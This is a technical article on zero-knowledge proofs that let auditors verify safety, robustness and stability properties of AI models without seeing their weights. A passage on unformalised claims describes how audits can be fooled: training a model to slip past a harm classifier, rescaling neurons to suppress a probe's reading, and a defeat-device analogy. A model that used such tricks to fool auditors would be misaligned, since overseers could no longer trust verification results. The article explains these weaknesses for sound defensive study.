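# Zero-knowledge proofs that a deployed AI model has a stated safety or stability property

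## What is a zero-knowledge proof about a model?

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined the idea in the 1980s. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces its use in machine learning from 2017 onwards. Here the information kept secret is often a model's weights, which are the numbers (sometimes billions of them) that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input.

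*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A hospital has trained a model that predicts a patient's risk from reported symptoms. An auditor wants to know whether a trivial change to the report, such as a typing error or a synonym, could change the prediction. The auditor could examine this directly with the model's weights, but the hospital will not share them because they are valuable property, can leak information about patients in the training data, and make the model easier to attack. The auditor will not take the hospital's word for the result because the hospital gains from it.

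In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer, here the hospital, is the prover, which holds the weights and makes the proof. The auditor is the verifier, which checks the proof without seeing the weights. The public claim is called the statement. The weights and auxiliary values from the computation are called the witness, the secret data that make the statement true.

Before it proves anything, the developer publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. A commitment has to be binding, so that the developer cannot later produce different weights that fit the same value, and hiding, so that the value discloses nothing about the weights. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, a system for auditing language models, use a construction by Torben Pedersen. Both parties know a list of elements g₁, …, gₘ and h of a mathematical group, chosen so that nobody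 can work out how one element relates to another. For a row of weights w₁, …, wₘ the developer draws a random number ρ and publishes

C = w₁g₁ + … + wₘgₘ + ρh.

Anyone who found a second row of weights with the same C would have solved the discrete logarithm problem in that group, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The term ρh hides the weights. Without it, an auditor could guess a row's values and confirm the guess by recomputing C, which is a real risk when each weight takes only a few possible values.

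A proof system for this case needs four properties:

- Completeness: if the statement is true of the committed weights, an honest developer can produce a proof that the auditor accepts, so a model that has the property does not fail the audit for cryptographic reasons.
- Soundness: a developer with limited computing power cannot get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability, so it cannot pass the audit by quietly using better-behaved weights than the ones it committed to.
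- Zero knowledge: the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement, so the audit does not cost the developer its secret.
- Succinctness: the proof is much shorter, and much faster to check, than the computation it is about, so the auditor does not need the developer's hardware.

The systems discussed here are sound only against a prover with limited computing power. In the textbook *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, Thaler (2023) reserves the word "argument" for such systems, in which convincing "proofs" of false statements exist but finding one would take an infeasible amount of computation. The literature usually calls these systems proofs.

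A proof is zero-knowledge if a simulator, a program with no access to the witness, can produce transcripts that nobody can tell apart from real ones. A real transcript therefore cannot contain usable information about the witness. *zkDL* (2023), a system for proofs about training, uses this comparison between real and simulated runs in its secrecy theorem.

### The form of the statement

Every statement about a committed model can take one general form:

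*I know weights W that open commitment C and satisfy R(W, public data).*

Opening C means being able to produce the weights and random numbers that yield C. R is a relation, a condition that either holds or does not. Peng and colleagues write R as an arithmetic circuit, which is a network of additions and multiplications. The circuit takes the public data and the witness as inputs, and its output is zero exactly when R holds.

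The words "I know" matter because of the random term ρ in Pedersen's construction. For any weights W, some choice of ρ would have given the same commitment C, so the claim that suitable weights merely exist would be true if any network of that shape satisfied R. Thaler makes a similar point about passwords. If Alice publishes a hash of her password, proving that some password has this hash shows little, since one may always exist. She has to prove that she knows one. A proof "of knowledge" gives this stronger assurance, and binding then ensures that the weights the developer knows are the only ones it can use.

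R determines what a proof is about. In the table below, f(W, x) is the output of the network with weights W on input x.

| Kind of proof | Relation R | Public data | Secret data besides W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property proof | Every input x within distance ε of x₀ receives the same classification as x₀ | x₀ and ε | A certificate, such as bounds on each neuron |
| Training proof | W is the result of running a stated procedure on dataset D from starting weights W₀ | The procedure, its settings, and commitments to D and W₀ | D, W₀ and the values computed during training |
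| Inference proof | f(W, x) = y | x and y | The values of the neurons on input x |

The property in the table is local robustness, which the hospital's auditor asked about. Here x₀ encodes one patient's symptoms, and ε is the largest change that counts as trivial. An auditor could choose a different property. Since no computer can try every input within distance ε, the witness has to include a certificate, which is data that makes the property faster to check than it was to establish.

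For training, *zkDL* uses one commitment to the training inputs, their labels and the initial weights, so the proof can refer to all of them without revealing any. In the relation for inference, which is the simplest, the client knows the question and the answer, and only the provider knows the weights.

The architecture, which is the number of layers and how the neurons are connected, is normally public in all of these. For example, in the inference protocol of *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), both parties know which neuron feeds which. The prover commits to the weights and to the activations, which are the neurons' values on a particular input.

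### From a network to equations

Neural networks run on floating-point numbers, but proof systems of this kind work in a finite field consisting of the integers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with every sum and product reduced to its remainder on division by p. In the field with seven elements, 5 + 4 = 2, and 1 divided by 3 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves remainder 1. Arithmetic in a field is exact and obeys the ordinary rules of algebra, which the checks described below rely on.

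To bring a network into the field, the developer quantises it, which means replacing real numbers by integers. It multiplies each number by a public scaling factor and rounds. Take a single neuron with inputs 1.23 and 0.4 and weights 0.5 and −0.75, and a scaling factor of 100. The numbers become 123, 40, 50 and −75, and the field represents −75 as p − 75. The weighted sum is

123 × 50 − 40 × 75 = 3150.

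Both factors in each product were scaled by 100, so the result, 3150, is scaled by 10,000 and represents 0.315. To return to a scale of 100, the developer divides by 100 and drops the remainder. Since 3150 = 100 × 31 + 50, the neuron's value becomes 31, which represents 0.31. The missing 0.005 is a quantisation error, and the proof is about the rounded network, not the floating-point original.

A layer does the same for many neurons at once, and the weighted sums form a matrix product. Matrix products use only additions and multiplications, so they can be computed directly in the field, but the remaining steps are harder to express there.

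The division is one of them. A field has no order, since −1 and p − 1 are the same element, so "smaller than 100" has no meaning by itself. If the auditor checked only the equation 3150 = 100q + r, the developer could pick any q and set r to 3150 − 100q. The proof therefore includes a range check, which shows that r lies between 0 and 99. The proof must also limit the range of q, because every element of a field is divisible by 100, so a false remainder would still satisfy the equation for some q, usually an enormous one.

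Activation functions are simple functions that a network applies after each weighted sum. One example is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Activation functions are not low-degree polynomials, so the proof uses a lookup table. The table lists every possible quantised input beside its output, and the developer proves that its own pair, here (31, 31), is a row of the table. Zhong and colleagues' system also uses lookups for range checks. To show that a number lies between l and r, the prover shows that it appears in the list l, l + 1, …, r. In Liang and colleagues' protocol, the auditor rebuilds every such table itself, because a developer that could choose the table could choose the activation function.

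Some functions have too wide a range of inputs for one table. An example is the exponential function, which language models use to turn scores into probabilities. Liang and colleagues split the input into digits and give each digit its own small table. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so multiplying the table entries gives the result.

The model's whole computation is now a long list of equations between field elements, plus a list of lookups. The developer commits to the values in them, and must then convince the auditor that every equation holds without revealing the values or making the auditor repeat the computation.

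### Why random checks suffice

Checking randomly chosen equations from the list would be a weak test, because if one equation in a million is false, a single check has only a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Encoding the equations as polynomials solves this problem, because a single false equation then makes the check fail at almost every point in the field.

Suppose the prover claims that two lists of a million numbers are identical. Each list determines a polynomial of degree below a million that passes through its numbers in order. Call these polynomials A and B. If the lists differ in at least one entry, A − B is not the zero polynomial. Katz's lecture *The Sum-Check Protocol and Applications* starts from the theorem that a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d has at most d roots. So A and B agree at fewer than a million points in the field.

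The verifier picks one point at random and compares the two values there. With d of about a million, or 2²⁰, and a field of about 2²⁵⁴ elements, a false identity passes this check with probability about 2²⁰/2²⁵⁴ = 2⁻²³⁴, so one check is enough in practice.

The prover has to commit to both polynomials before it learns the random point. Otherwise, it could construct two different polynomials that agree at that point. This is one reason these systems use commitments at every stage, for the intermediate values as well as the weights.

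Many systems use polynomials in several variables. Liang and colleagues treat a table with 2ⁿ entries as a function of the n binary digits of each entry's position, and extend it to a polynomial in n variables in which no variable is squared. For a table with two entries, T(0) and T(1), the polynomial is (1 − X)·T(0) + X·T(1), which equals the two entries at X = 0 and X = 1 and is also defined for every other X in the field. The same bound applies in n variables, since a nonzero polynomial of total degree d vanishes on at most a fraction d/|F| of all points, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. A table of about a million entries needs only 20 variables and its polynomial has degree at most 20, so the chance of error is even smaller.

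### The sum-check protocol

Comparing two polynomials at a point is enough when the claim is that two tables are equal. A matrix product makes a different sort of claim, about sums. If Y = XW, each entry of Y is a sum of products of entries of X and W. After the extension to polynomials, the same relation holds at every point (u, v) of the field, not only at the positions of actual entries:

Y(u, v) = Σ X(u, b)·W(b, v),

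where b runs over all strings of binary digits that number the columns of X. If the verifier picks u and v at random, this one equation tests the whole matrix product. The sum may still have thousands of terms, and the verifier cannot see any of them.

The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990, reduces such a sum to a single term. The prover claims that a polynomial g in n variables has the sum c when each variable runs over 0 and 1. They then proceed as follows:

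1. The prover leaves the first variable free, adds up g over all values of the others, and sends the result, a polynomial g₁ in one variable.
2. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = c. It then draws a random field element v₁ and sends it to the prover. The claim to be settled is now that g has the sum g₁(v₁) when the first variable is fixed at v₁.
3. They do the same with the next variable, and go on until every variable has a random value. The verifier is left with one claim, about the value of g at the point (v₁, …, vₙ).

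MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, works through an example in the field with seven elements, where arithmetic is modulo 7. The polynomial is x₁ + x₂, and its sum over the four combinations of 0 and 1 is 4. The prover answers honestly in the first round, and the verifier draws v₁ = 5, which leaves the claim that 5 + x₂ sums to 4 over x₂ = 0 and 1. That claim is correct, since 5 + 6 = 11, which is 4 modulo 7. In the second round, the prover cheats by sending 4x₂ instead of 5 + x₂. The values of 4x₂ at 0 and 1 also add to 4, so the verifier continues and draws v₂ = 3. The prover's polynomial then gives 12, which is 5 modulo 7, but x₁ + x₂ at (5, 3) is 8, which is 1 modulo 7, so the verifier rejects.

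The cheat would have worked if the verifier had drawn 4, where both polynomials equal 2. The chance of that is one in seven, which is why real systems use very large fields. In general, a prover that starts from a false sum must send a false polynomial in some round, and that polynomial agrees with the true one on at most d points. Over n rounds, the prover's chance of escaping detection is at most n·d/|F|.

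Sum-check reduces a claim to one about a polynomial's value at a random point, which the verifier must still check. For a model, that polynomial comes from secret weights, so the verifier can't compute the value directly. With a polynomial commitment, the prover can state the value and prove that it is the committed polynomial's value at that point.

Liang and colleagues apply these steps to a whole network, working backward from the output. Sum-check reduces a claim about the last layer's output to a claim about that layer's weights and a claim about its input. The claim about the weights is checked against the commitment to them. The last layer's input is the previous layer's output, so the procedure repeats until it reaches the model's own input, which the auditor knows. Lookups are part of the same procedure. If the values S₁, S₂, … all come from a table T₁, T₂, …, and mⱼ counts how often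 Tⱼ occurs among them, then for a random β the sum of all 1/(β + Sᵢ) equals the sum of all mⱼ/(β + Tⱼ), and sum-check can handle both sides.

The protocol by itself is not zero-knowledge, as Justin Thaler noted in a 2020 essay for ZKProof, a standards initiative for such proofs. The prover sends polynomials that are sums over secret values and could leak information about them. To prevent this, the prover adds random masking polynomials to its messages and proves the final values against hiding commitments, without sending the tables.

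### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

So far the auditor has had to take part in every round of sum-check, but it only sends random field elements, which don't depend on any secret. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir showed in 1986 that a hash function can supply these elements instead. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string that nobody can predict without computing it. At each round the prover hashes the statement, the commitment and everything it has sent so far, and uses the result as the next random point. If the prover changes a message to suit that point, the hash changes and gives a different point.

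A prover working alone can try again as often as it likes, which an auditor taking part in the exchange would not allow. Because the field is large, each attempt to pass off a false proof has a 2⁻²³⁴ chance of success, so even 2⁸⁰ attempts have only about a 2⁻¹⁵⁴ chance. The method assumes that the hash behaves like a random function, and an implementation that omits part of the exchange from the hash can accept forged proofs.

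The result is a single file that the auditor, a regulator, a customer or anyone else with the commitment and the statement can verify by recomputing the hashes and running the checks. Thaler describes a standard way to build such a proof, which is to start with an interactive proof, add a polynomial commitment to make it succinct, and apply the Fiat–Shamir technique to remove the interaction. With the masking included, the proof is called a zk-SNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge).

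### Checkpoints

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the optimiser, which is the algorithm that carries out the training, uses the current weights and some data to compute how to adjust every weight. A checkpoint is the complete set of weights at one moment. A developer may save many checkpoints during a run and release only the last, and any later fine-tuning produces more.

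A commitment to the weights belongs to exactly one checkpoint. The developer can compute it once and use it for any number of proofs about those weights. Activations depend on the input, so each proof needs a new commitment to them. If even one quantised weight changes, the new weights do not open C, and the developer has to publish a new commitment and prove R again for the new checkpoint.

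## Which safety and stability properties can be stated precisely enough to prove?

Before a developer can prove anything about its model's weights, it has to agree with the auditor on a relation R that a computer can evaluate. R needs a formula, a domain (the inputs for which the formula must hold) and a threshold. For example, R could require that, for every input within distance 0.1 of a given patient's record, the score for high risk minus the score for low risk is at least zero. A claim such as "the model tolerates typing errors" is too vague to prove because it specifies none of the three.

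Zhong and colleagues write a large family of such statements in one form:

C·f(W, x) ≤ u for every x in a region B.

Here f(W, x) is the list of the network's outputs, C is a public matrix that combines them, and u is a public list of limits. To state robustness against one wrong class, we make C subtract the predicted class's score from the wrong class's score and set u to zero. For a model that recommends drug doses, C could select the dose and u could be the largest dose allowed.

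The word "stable" needs more care, because it has three meanings:

- Small changes to the model's input cause only small changes to its output.
- A system that the model steers returns to a safe state after a disturbance.
- The model itself changes little from one version to the next.

### Small changes to the input

Local robustness concerns a single input x₀ and its neighbours, so a proof for one patient does not cover the next. It also does not imply accuracy, since a classifier that gives every patient the same answer is perfectly robust.

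A Lipschitz bound covers all inputs at once. A network has Lipschitz constant L if

‖f(W, x) − f(W, y)‖ ≤ L·‖x − y‖ for all x and y,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. *Control the GNN* (2024) derives such a bound for networks with ReLU activations. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, and a layer stretches distances by at most its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can lengthen a vector. L is therefore at most the product of the layers' norms.

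If a network has two layers with norms 3 and 2, its Lipschitz constant L is at most 6. Suppose the top score leads the runner-up by 1.7 on some input. The lead can shrink by at most √2 × 6, or about 8.5, per unit of distance, so every input within distance 0.2 gets the same classification.

Spectral norms are awkward to compute in a circuit, but a circuit can easily add up the squares of a matrix's entries, and that sum is at least the square of the spectral norm. Both this substitution and multiplying the bounds across layers overestimate the network's sensitivity. A single input rarely gets the largest stretch from every layer, so a deep network may be robust and still have a bound too large to be useful.

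### Return to a safe state

Control theory studies systems that a controller steers step by step. Take a state x, such as a temperature's deviation from its target, that follows

x' = 1.2x + u,

where x' is the state one step later and u is the controller's action. Without a controller, the deviation grows by 20% per step. The controller applies u = −kx, and the developer keeps k secret. Substituting gives x' = (1.2 − k)x, so after n steps the state is (1.2 − k)ⁿ times its starting value. It shrinks to zero exactly when |1.2 − k| is below 1, that is, when k lies between 0.2 and 2.2.

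With k = 1, a deviation of 10 becomes 2, then 0.4, then 0.08. With k = 0.1, the controller is too weak, and the deviation grows to 11, then 12.1. With k = 2.5, it overcorrects, and the deviation becomes −13, then 16.9.

A range proof on the committed k is therefore enough. With a scaling factor of 100, the developer proves that the committed integer lies between 21 and 219. The auditor learns that the system is stable and nothing else about k.

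A small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee this kind of stability. The controller u = −kx has Lipschitz constant k, so it reacts more gently to changes in its input with k = 0.1 than with k = 1, but the temperature runs away with k = 0.1 and not with k = 1.

A neural controller has no single number k to check. Control theorists use a Lyapunov function instead, which assigns each state a number that behaves like energy. Write the system as x' = g(x, π(W, x)), where π is the network that chooses the action, and let x* be the target state. The system returns to x* from nearby states if there is a continuous function V with

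- V(x*) = 0 and V(x) > 0 at every other state in a region around x*;
- V(g(x, π(W, x))) < V(x) at every state in the region except x*.

In the temperature example, V(x) = x² works because V(x') = (1.2 − k)²V(x), which is smaller than V(x) for exactly the same values of k.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, turn the second condition into a question about a single function,

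F(x) = V(x) − V(g(x, π(W, x))).

Computing F means passing the state through the controller, then the equations of motion, then V. Each of these is a chain of elementary operations, so F is in effect one larger network that takes a state and outputs a single number. If a lower bound on that number is above zero across a box of states, V falls from every state in the box. A robustness proof also has to bound a network's output over a region.

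F is zero at x*, so no lower bound on F can be strictly positive there. In one example, Li and colleagues require V to fall by a tenth at each step, with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. A trajectory that stays in the box then ends with V at or below about 10⁻⁵, so it gets close to the target but may not reach it.

A step could also take the state outside the box, where nothing has been checked. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) therefore certifies only the states where V(x) is below some level ρ, and searches for the largest ρ that passes. If each next state also stays inside the box, V stays below ρ along any trajectory that starts in the certified set, because V only decreases.

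If the developer keeps V secret as well, it must also prove that V is positive. Otherwise it could choose V(x) = −x², which decreases at every step of an unstable system whose state x keeps moving further from zero.

A barrier certificate establishes a weaker property, that the system never enters an unsafe state. *Control Closure Certificates* (2025) defines it as a function 𝓑 that is at most zero at every starting state and above zero at every unsafe one. From any state where 𝓑 is at most zero, some action must keep 𝓑 at most zero. The temperature system with k = 0.2 shows the difference from Lyapunov stability. Its state never changes, so it stays safe if it starts safe, but a disturbance never dies away.

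Because the condition refers to "some action", the certificate proves that a safe controller exists, whereas an auditor wants to know whether the committed controller is safe. A property proof therefore has to replace "some action" with π(W, x), which turns the condition into another bound on a network's output.

### Zero-knowledge proofs for control

A search of the literature up to October 2026 found no zero-knowledge proof of a Lyapunov or barrier condition for a neural controller. The closest work proves similar conditions for simpler objects.

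In *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026) prove properties of secret software, for example that a program opening a network connection does not wait forever for a reply. Their certificate is a public ranking function, which gives each program state a whole number. The number never rises from one step to the next, and it falls at every step that counts towards a violation. A whole number cannot keep falling forever, so the violation cannot continue forever.

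This is nearly the Lyapunov condition. Within two hours, the prototype handled systems with about 2¹² states in general, and about 2²¹ states when simple linear rules described the system. It does not handle neural networks, and adapting it would mean replacing the linear rules with thousands of nonlinear neurons.

Nagaraj (2026), in *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance*, considers several AI models in one institution that keep adapting and influence each other, for instance through shared fine-tuning. A secret matrix A records which model influences which, γ is the strength of the influence, and α is the rate at which each model returns to its reference point. The system is stable if the matrix αI + γ(A + Aᵀ)/2 is positive definite, where I is the identity matrix. The prover shows this using a triangular matrix L for which LLᵀ equals that matrix.

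For five models and α = 0.1, the certificate allows γ up to 0.40 if all the models influence each other equally, but only 0.08 if they all depend on one hub. Nagaraj's simulations test these dynamics, which he calls an idealisation, but not the proof system. The proposed circuit range-checks only the diagonal of L. It would have to bound the other entries too, because division always succeeds in a finite field, and a suitable L can exist there even for a matrix that is not positive definite.

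Nagaraj also warns against relying on a firm's daily proof that the Lyapunov inequality holds at its models' current weights. He shows that once the coefficients are in the stable range, the inequality holds at all possible weights, and by a wider margin as the weights grow, so a system whose weights had blown up would pass most easily. The governance workflow later in his paper still includes this daily proof. His warning applies to every property proof, so an auditor should check which models would fail a formula before accepting it.

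Other work in control engineering proves that a computer ran a controller correctly. *Verifiable computations for dynamic encrypted control* (2026) cites succinct proofs for flight controllers' computations. These are inference proofs, and the temperature controller with k = 0.1 would have a valid one at every step even as the temperature diverged.

Stabile, Lucia and colleagues (2024), in *A Verifiable Computing Scheme for Encrypted Control Systems*, judged zero-knowledge proofs too slow for real-time control. That objection applies to proving every action, but a developer can produce a stability proof about fixed weights before the controller runs.

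### Change between versions

For the third meaning of stability, the formula compares two sets of weights, W₁ and W₂. It can limit the change in the weights themselves, ‖W₂ − W₁‖ ≤ δ, or the change in behaviour, ‖f(W₂, x) − f(W₁, x)‖ ≤ δ for every x in a region. Neither limit implies that either version is safe. Lowering k from 0.25 to 0.15 changes it by only 0.1 but makes the temperature system unstable.

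### Fairness, scores and listed inputs

Several other properties have exact formulas:

| Property | Formula | Domain | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual fairness | Two applicants receive the same decision | All pairs in a region who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex | No difference allowed |
| Group fairness | The gap between two groups' approval rates is at most τ | A fixed dataset | τ, for example 2 percentage points |
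| Test score | The share of correct answers is at least s | A fixed test set | s, for example 90% |
| Output limits | f(W, xᵢ) ≤ uᵢ | A list of inputs x₁, …, xₙ | The limits uᵢ |

Individual fairness covers a whole region of possible applicants, so it needs a certificate, as robustness does. Zhong and colleagues report that an earlier zero-knowledge system for fairness could handle models with only about 100 parameters. The other three properties need no certificate, because the circuit can run the model on each item on a list, count or compare the results, and finish with a range check. The amount of computation grows with the length of the list, and the proof does not cover inputs that are not on it.

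*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) places fairness proofs at two stages: the raw data and the evaluation of the finished model. A proof at one stage cannot replace a proof at the other, since a model trained on a balanced dataset can still treat two groups differently.

### Claims without an agreed formula

In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) note that every audit needs a baseline set in advance, which may be a technical specification, a legal requirement or an ethical principle. A technical specification can often serve as R directly, but a law or principle must first be translated into a formula. There is no agreed formula for the claims people most want proved about advanced AI.

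The domain of "does not help build weapons" would be all possible conversations, which is enormous but well defined. The formula is harder to write, because whether an answer helps depends on what the reader already knows, what equipment they have and what other answers they have collected. "Is honest" depends on whether a model's statements match its beliefs, and researchers have no agreed way to read beliefs from weights. A definition of "is aligned" would also have to specify whose intentions the model should follow.

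Developers can prove substitutes for these claims. In one, a separate classifier model, G, scores each answer for harmfulness, and the developer proves that the score is below 0.1 for every prompt on a list. The proof establishes exactly how G scored the answers, but G makes mistakes and may miss harm that comes from combining several individually harmless answers. A developer can also train its model against G until the model produces harmful answers that G scores below 0.1.

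Another substitute is a probe, a small function that estimates from the model's activations, for example, whether the model is stating something it represents as false. The developer would prove that the probe's output stays below a threshold. But the probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanied falsehood in its training examples.

The developer can also tamper with a probe's reading. In a ReLU network, dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 100 leaves every output unchanged. The neuron's activation becomes 100 times smaller, so a probe that sums activations rescaled this way gives a reading 100 times smaller. This could deceive an auditor who fixed the probe before the developer committed to the model's weights.

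A benchmark score covers only the cases in the benchmark. Scaramuzza and colleagues recall Volkswagen's "defeat device", software that recognised when a car was in a laboratory emissions test and changed the engine's behaviour. A zero-knowledge proof that this software met the limits under test conditions would have been valid, because it did meet them. A proof could have exposed the problem only if it had also covered driving on the road.

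### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think AI safety should rest on formal specifications despite these difficulties. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification within the world model.

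In the temperature example, x' = 1.2x + u is the world model, returning to zero is the specification, and the range proof serves as the verifier.

They argue mainly by comparison with critical infrastructure, which already has to meet high safety standards. AI systems may soon be at least as critical, so they argue that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence strong enough to justify high confidence that a system is safe. On this view, the lack of a formula for "does not help build weapons" is a reason to work on specifications.

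Critics doubt that anyone can write the world models. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. He adds that even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that specifications about biological harm would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

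Agustin Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that the approach does not require a failure rate of zero, because a specification can limit the probability of harm. This answers the objection, but someone still has to justify the probabilities, which come from the same world model.

The temperature example shows why the world model matters. If the true coefficient is 1.5 instead of 1.2, a controller with k = 0.3 passes the audit even though the deviation grows by 20% per step. The auditor can prevent this by requiring stability for every coefficient between 1.1 and 1.5, which narrows the range for k to between 0.5 and 2.1. The range from 1.1 to 1.5 is called a sound overapproximation because it includes everything the real system might do and possibly more. But if the auditor knows only that the coefficient lies between 0 and 2, no value of k passes.

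In the discussion of the defenders' post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one commenter called it "risible" to claim that overapproximations of the real world could be sound and still tight enough to be useful. Another comment raised the question of how anyone would construct one for human psychology, or specify that an AI will not exploit that psychology. A defender suggested requiring that the system influence people's minds only by achieving goals agreed in advance. The critic answered that this still permits indirect manipulation.

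The critics make the stronger case on claims about people and biology, where nobody has produced the kind of world model the approach needs. Their objection is much weaker for engineered systems, where engineers can measure a coefficient and put an interval around it. It hardly applies to robustness or individual fairness, whose formulas refer only to the network and its inputs. Zero-knowledge proofs do not change this, because hiding the weights does not make a world model more accurate.

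The two sides agree most about software, where formal rules define what a program does. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes using AI to write formally verified programs, though he says it cannot replace work on the safety of AI itself.

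## How can a property be proved for every input in a region while the weights stay hidden?

A robustness proof uses a certificate to cover a whole region of inputs. The certificate is often hard to find but easy to check, just as finding the factors of 8051 may take dozens of trial divisions, but confirming that they are 83 and 97 takes a single multiplication.

Zero-knowledge systems for robustness use this difference. The developer searches for a certificate on its own computer, outside the proof system, and can try as many candidates as it likes. It then commits to one and proves in zero knowledge only that it passes the check. The search needs no proof, because a certificate that passes is valid however the developer found it. A poor search may make the developer fail an audit it could have passed, but it can't lead the auditor to accept a false claim.

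### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input x, which lies between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x). The margin, here the predicted class's score minus the other class's score, is

margin = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂.

The developer wants to prove that the margin stays above zero on the whole interval. It does, because h₁ + h₂ equals the absolute value of x, so the margin never falls below 0.5. Large networks can't be simplified this way, and the auditor couldn't do it even for this network without seeing the weights.

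The simplest certificate gives each neuron a separate interval. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This certificate fails even though the property holds, because its worst case, h₁ = h₂ = 1, would require x to be both 1 and −1.

A better certificate bounds each neuron by a line in x, which preserves the connection between them. For x between −1 and 1,

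h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2.

When we add the two lines, x cancels and leaves h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1. The margin is therefore at least 0.5, which is its true minimum.

The verifier still has to know that each line lies on or above its neuron at infinitely many points. ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. Checking each line at its two endpoints is therefore enough. At x = −1, h₁ and its line both equal 0, and at x = 1 they both equal 1. h₂ and its line both equal 1 at x = −1 and 0 at x = 1.

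The certificate has to stay secret too. Suppose the developer published the range of a first-layer neuron's weighted sum when each input can vary by up to ε from its value in x₀. The centre of that range is w·x₀ + b, where w is the neuron's weights and b is its bias. An auditor who saw the centres for enough different x₀ could solve a system of linear equations for w and b.

### How CROWN finds the lines

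CROWN, an algorithm that Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, finds such bounds for networks with many layers. It works backward from the quantity of interest to the input, alternating between two steps.

The first step replaces each activation function by a line. For a lower bound on the margin, CROWN must choose the line according to the sign of the neuron's coefficient. A positive coefficient calls for a line below the activation function and a negative one for a line above it, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. In the example both coefficients are −1. Write z₁ and z₂ for the neurons' weighted sums before ReLU. The line above ReLU is (z + 1)/2 in both cases, so

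margin ≥ 1.5 − (z₁ + 1)/2 − (z₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5 − z₁/2 − z₂/2.

The second step replaces the weighted sums by their definitions. Here z₁ = x and z₂ = −x, which gives

margin ≥ 0.5 − x/2 + x/2 = 0.5.

In a deeper network, each z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so CROWN repeats both steps until the bound depends only on the input.

The result is a linear function of the input, which CROWN then turns into a number in a step called concretisation. For a lower bound, it sets each input to the bottom of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the top if negative. For example, if x₁ is within 0.1 of 1 and x₂ is within 0.1 of 2, the minimum of 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 is 3 × 0.9 − 2 × 2.1 + 1 = −0.5.

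The line (z + 1)/2 lies above ReLU only while z is between −1 and 1. In general, if z ranges from l to u and the range includes zero, the line is u(z − l)/(u − l). CROWN therefore needs the range of every neuron in the earlier layers before it can bound a neuron in a later layer. It computes these ranges the same way, with a backward pass from each layer in turn.

For m layers of n neurons, the work grows in proportion to m²n³, because there are up to m backward passes of up to m steps, and each step multiplies two n × n matrices. Doubling the width makes the computation take about eight times as long, and doubling the depth makes it take about four times as long.

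### Turning a run of CROWN into a proof

Zhong and colleagues combine CROWN with zero-knowledge proofs in a system called PANDA (Proofs of Automated Neural-network Derived Affine bounds). The developer and the auditor first agree on the input x₀, the radius ε, the architecture and the limits on the output. The region contains every input in which each coordinate differs from x₀ by at most ε. The protocol then runs as follows:

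1. The developer runs CROWN on the quantised network and keeps a transcript. It contains every linear function from the backward passes, the range of every neuron and the lines that bound each activation function.
2. The developer commits to the weights and to the whole transcript.
3. For each step in the transcript, the developer proves that the result follows from the values before it.
4. The developer proves that the final bound meets the agreed limit, which takes one range check for each limit.

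Much of the transcript consists of matrix products and sums, which sum-check handles well. Splitting coefficients by sign is harder because a finite field has no order, so PANDA uses a lookup table for ReLU. The prover writes each coefficient A as A₊ + A₋, its positive and negative parts, and shows that the pairs (A, A₊) and (−A, −A₋) both appear in the table. For A = −3, the pairs are (−3, 0) and (3, 3), so A₊ is 0 and A₋ is −3. After the split, each update in the backward pass needs only multiplication and addition.

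The individual proofs must also use consistent values. Otherwise a developer could split one matrix correctly and use a different matrix in the next step. The prover therefore uses the same commitment wherever a value recurs, or proves that two committed values are equal. The auditor uses the public architecture to determine which proofs it should receive, and rejects the submission if any is missing, duplicated or in the wrong place.

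For ReLU, the prover shows that the upper line meets the function at both ends of the neuron's range, as in the hand-worked example. The lower line is az, where a is 0 or 1. Both choices are valid everywhere because ReLU(z) is always at least 0 and at least z, so the proof only has to show that a(a − 1) = 0 and that the lower line passes through the origin. If a range check replaces the equation a(a − 1) = 0, the prover can use any a between 0 and 1.

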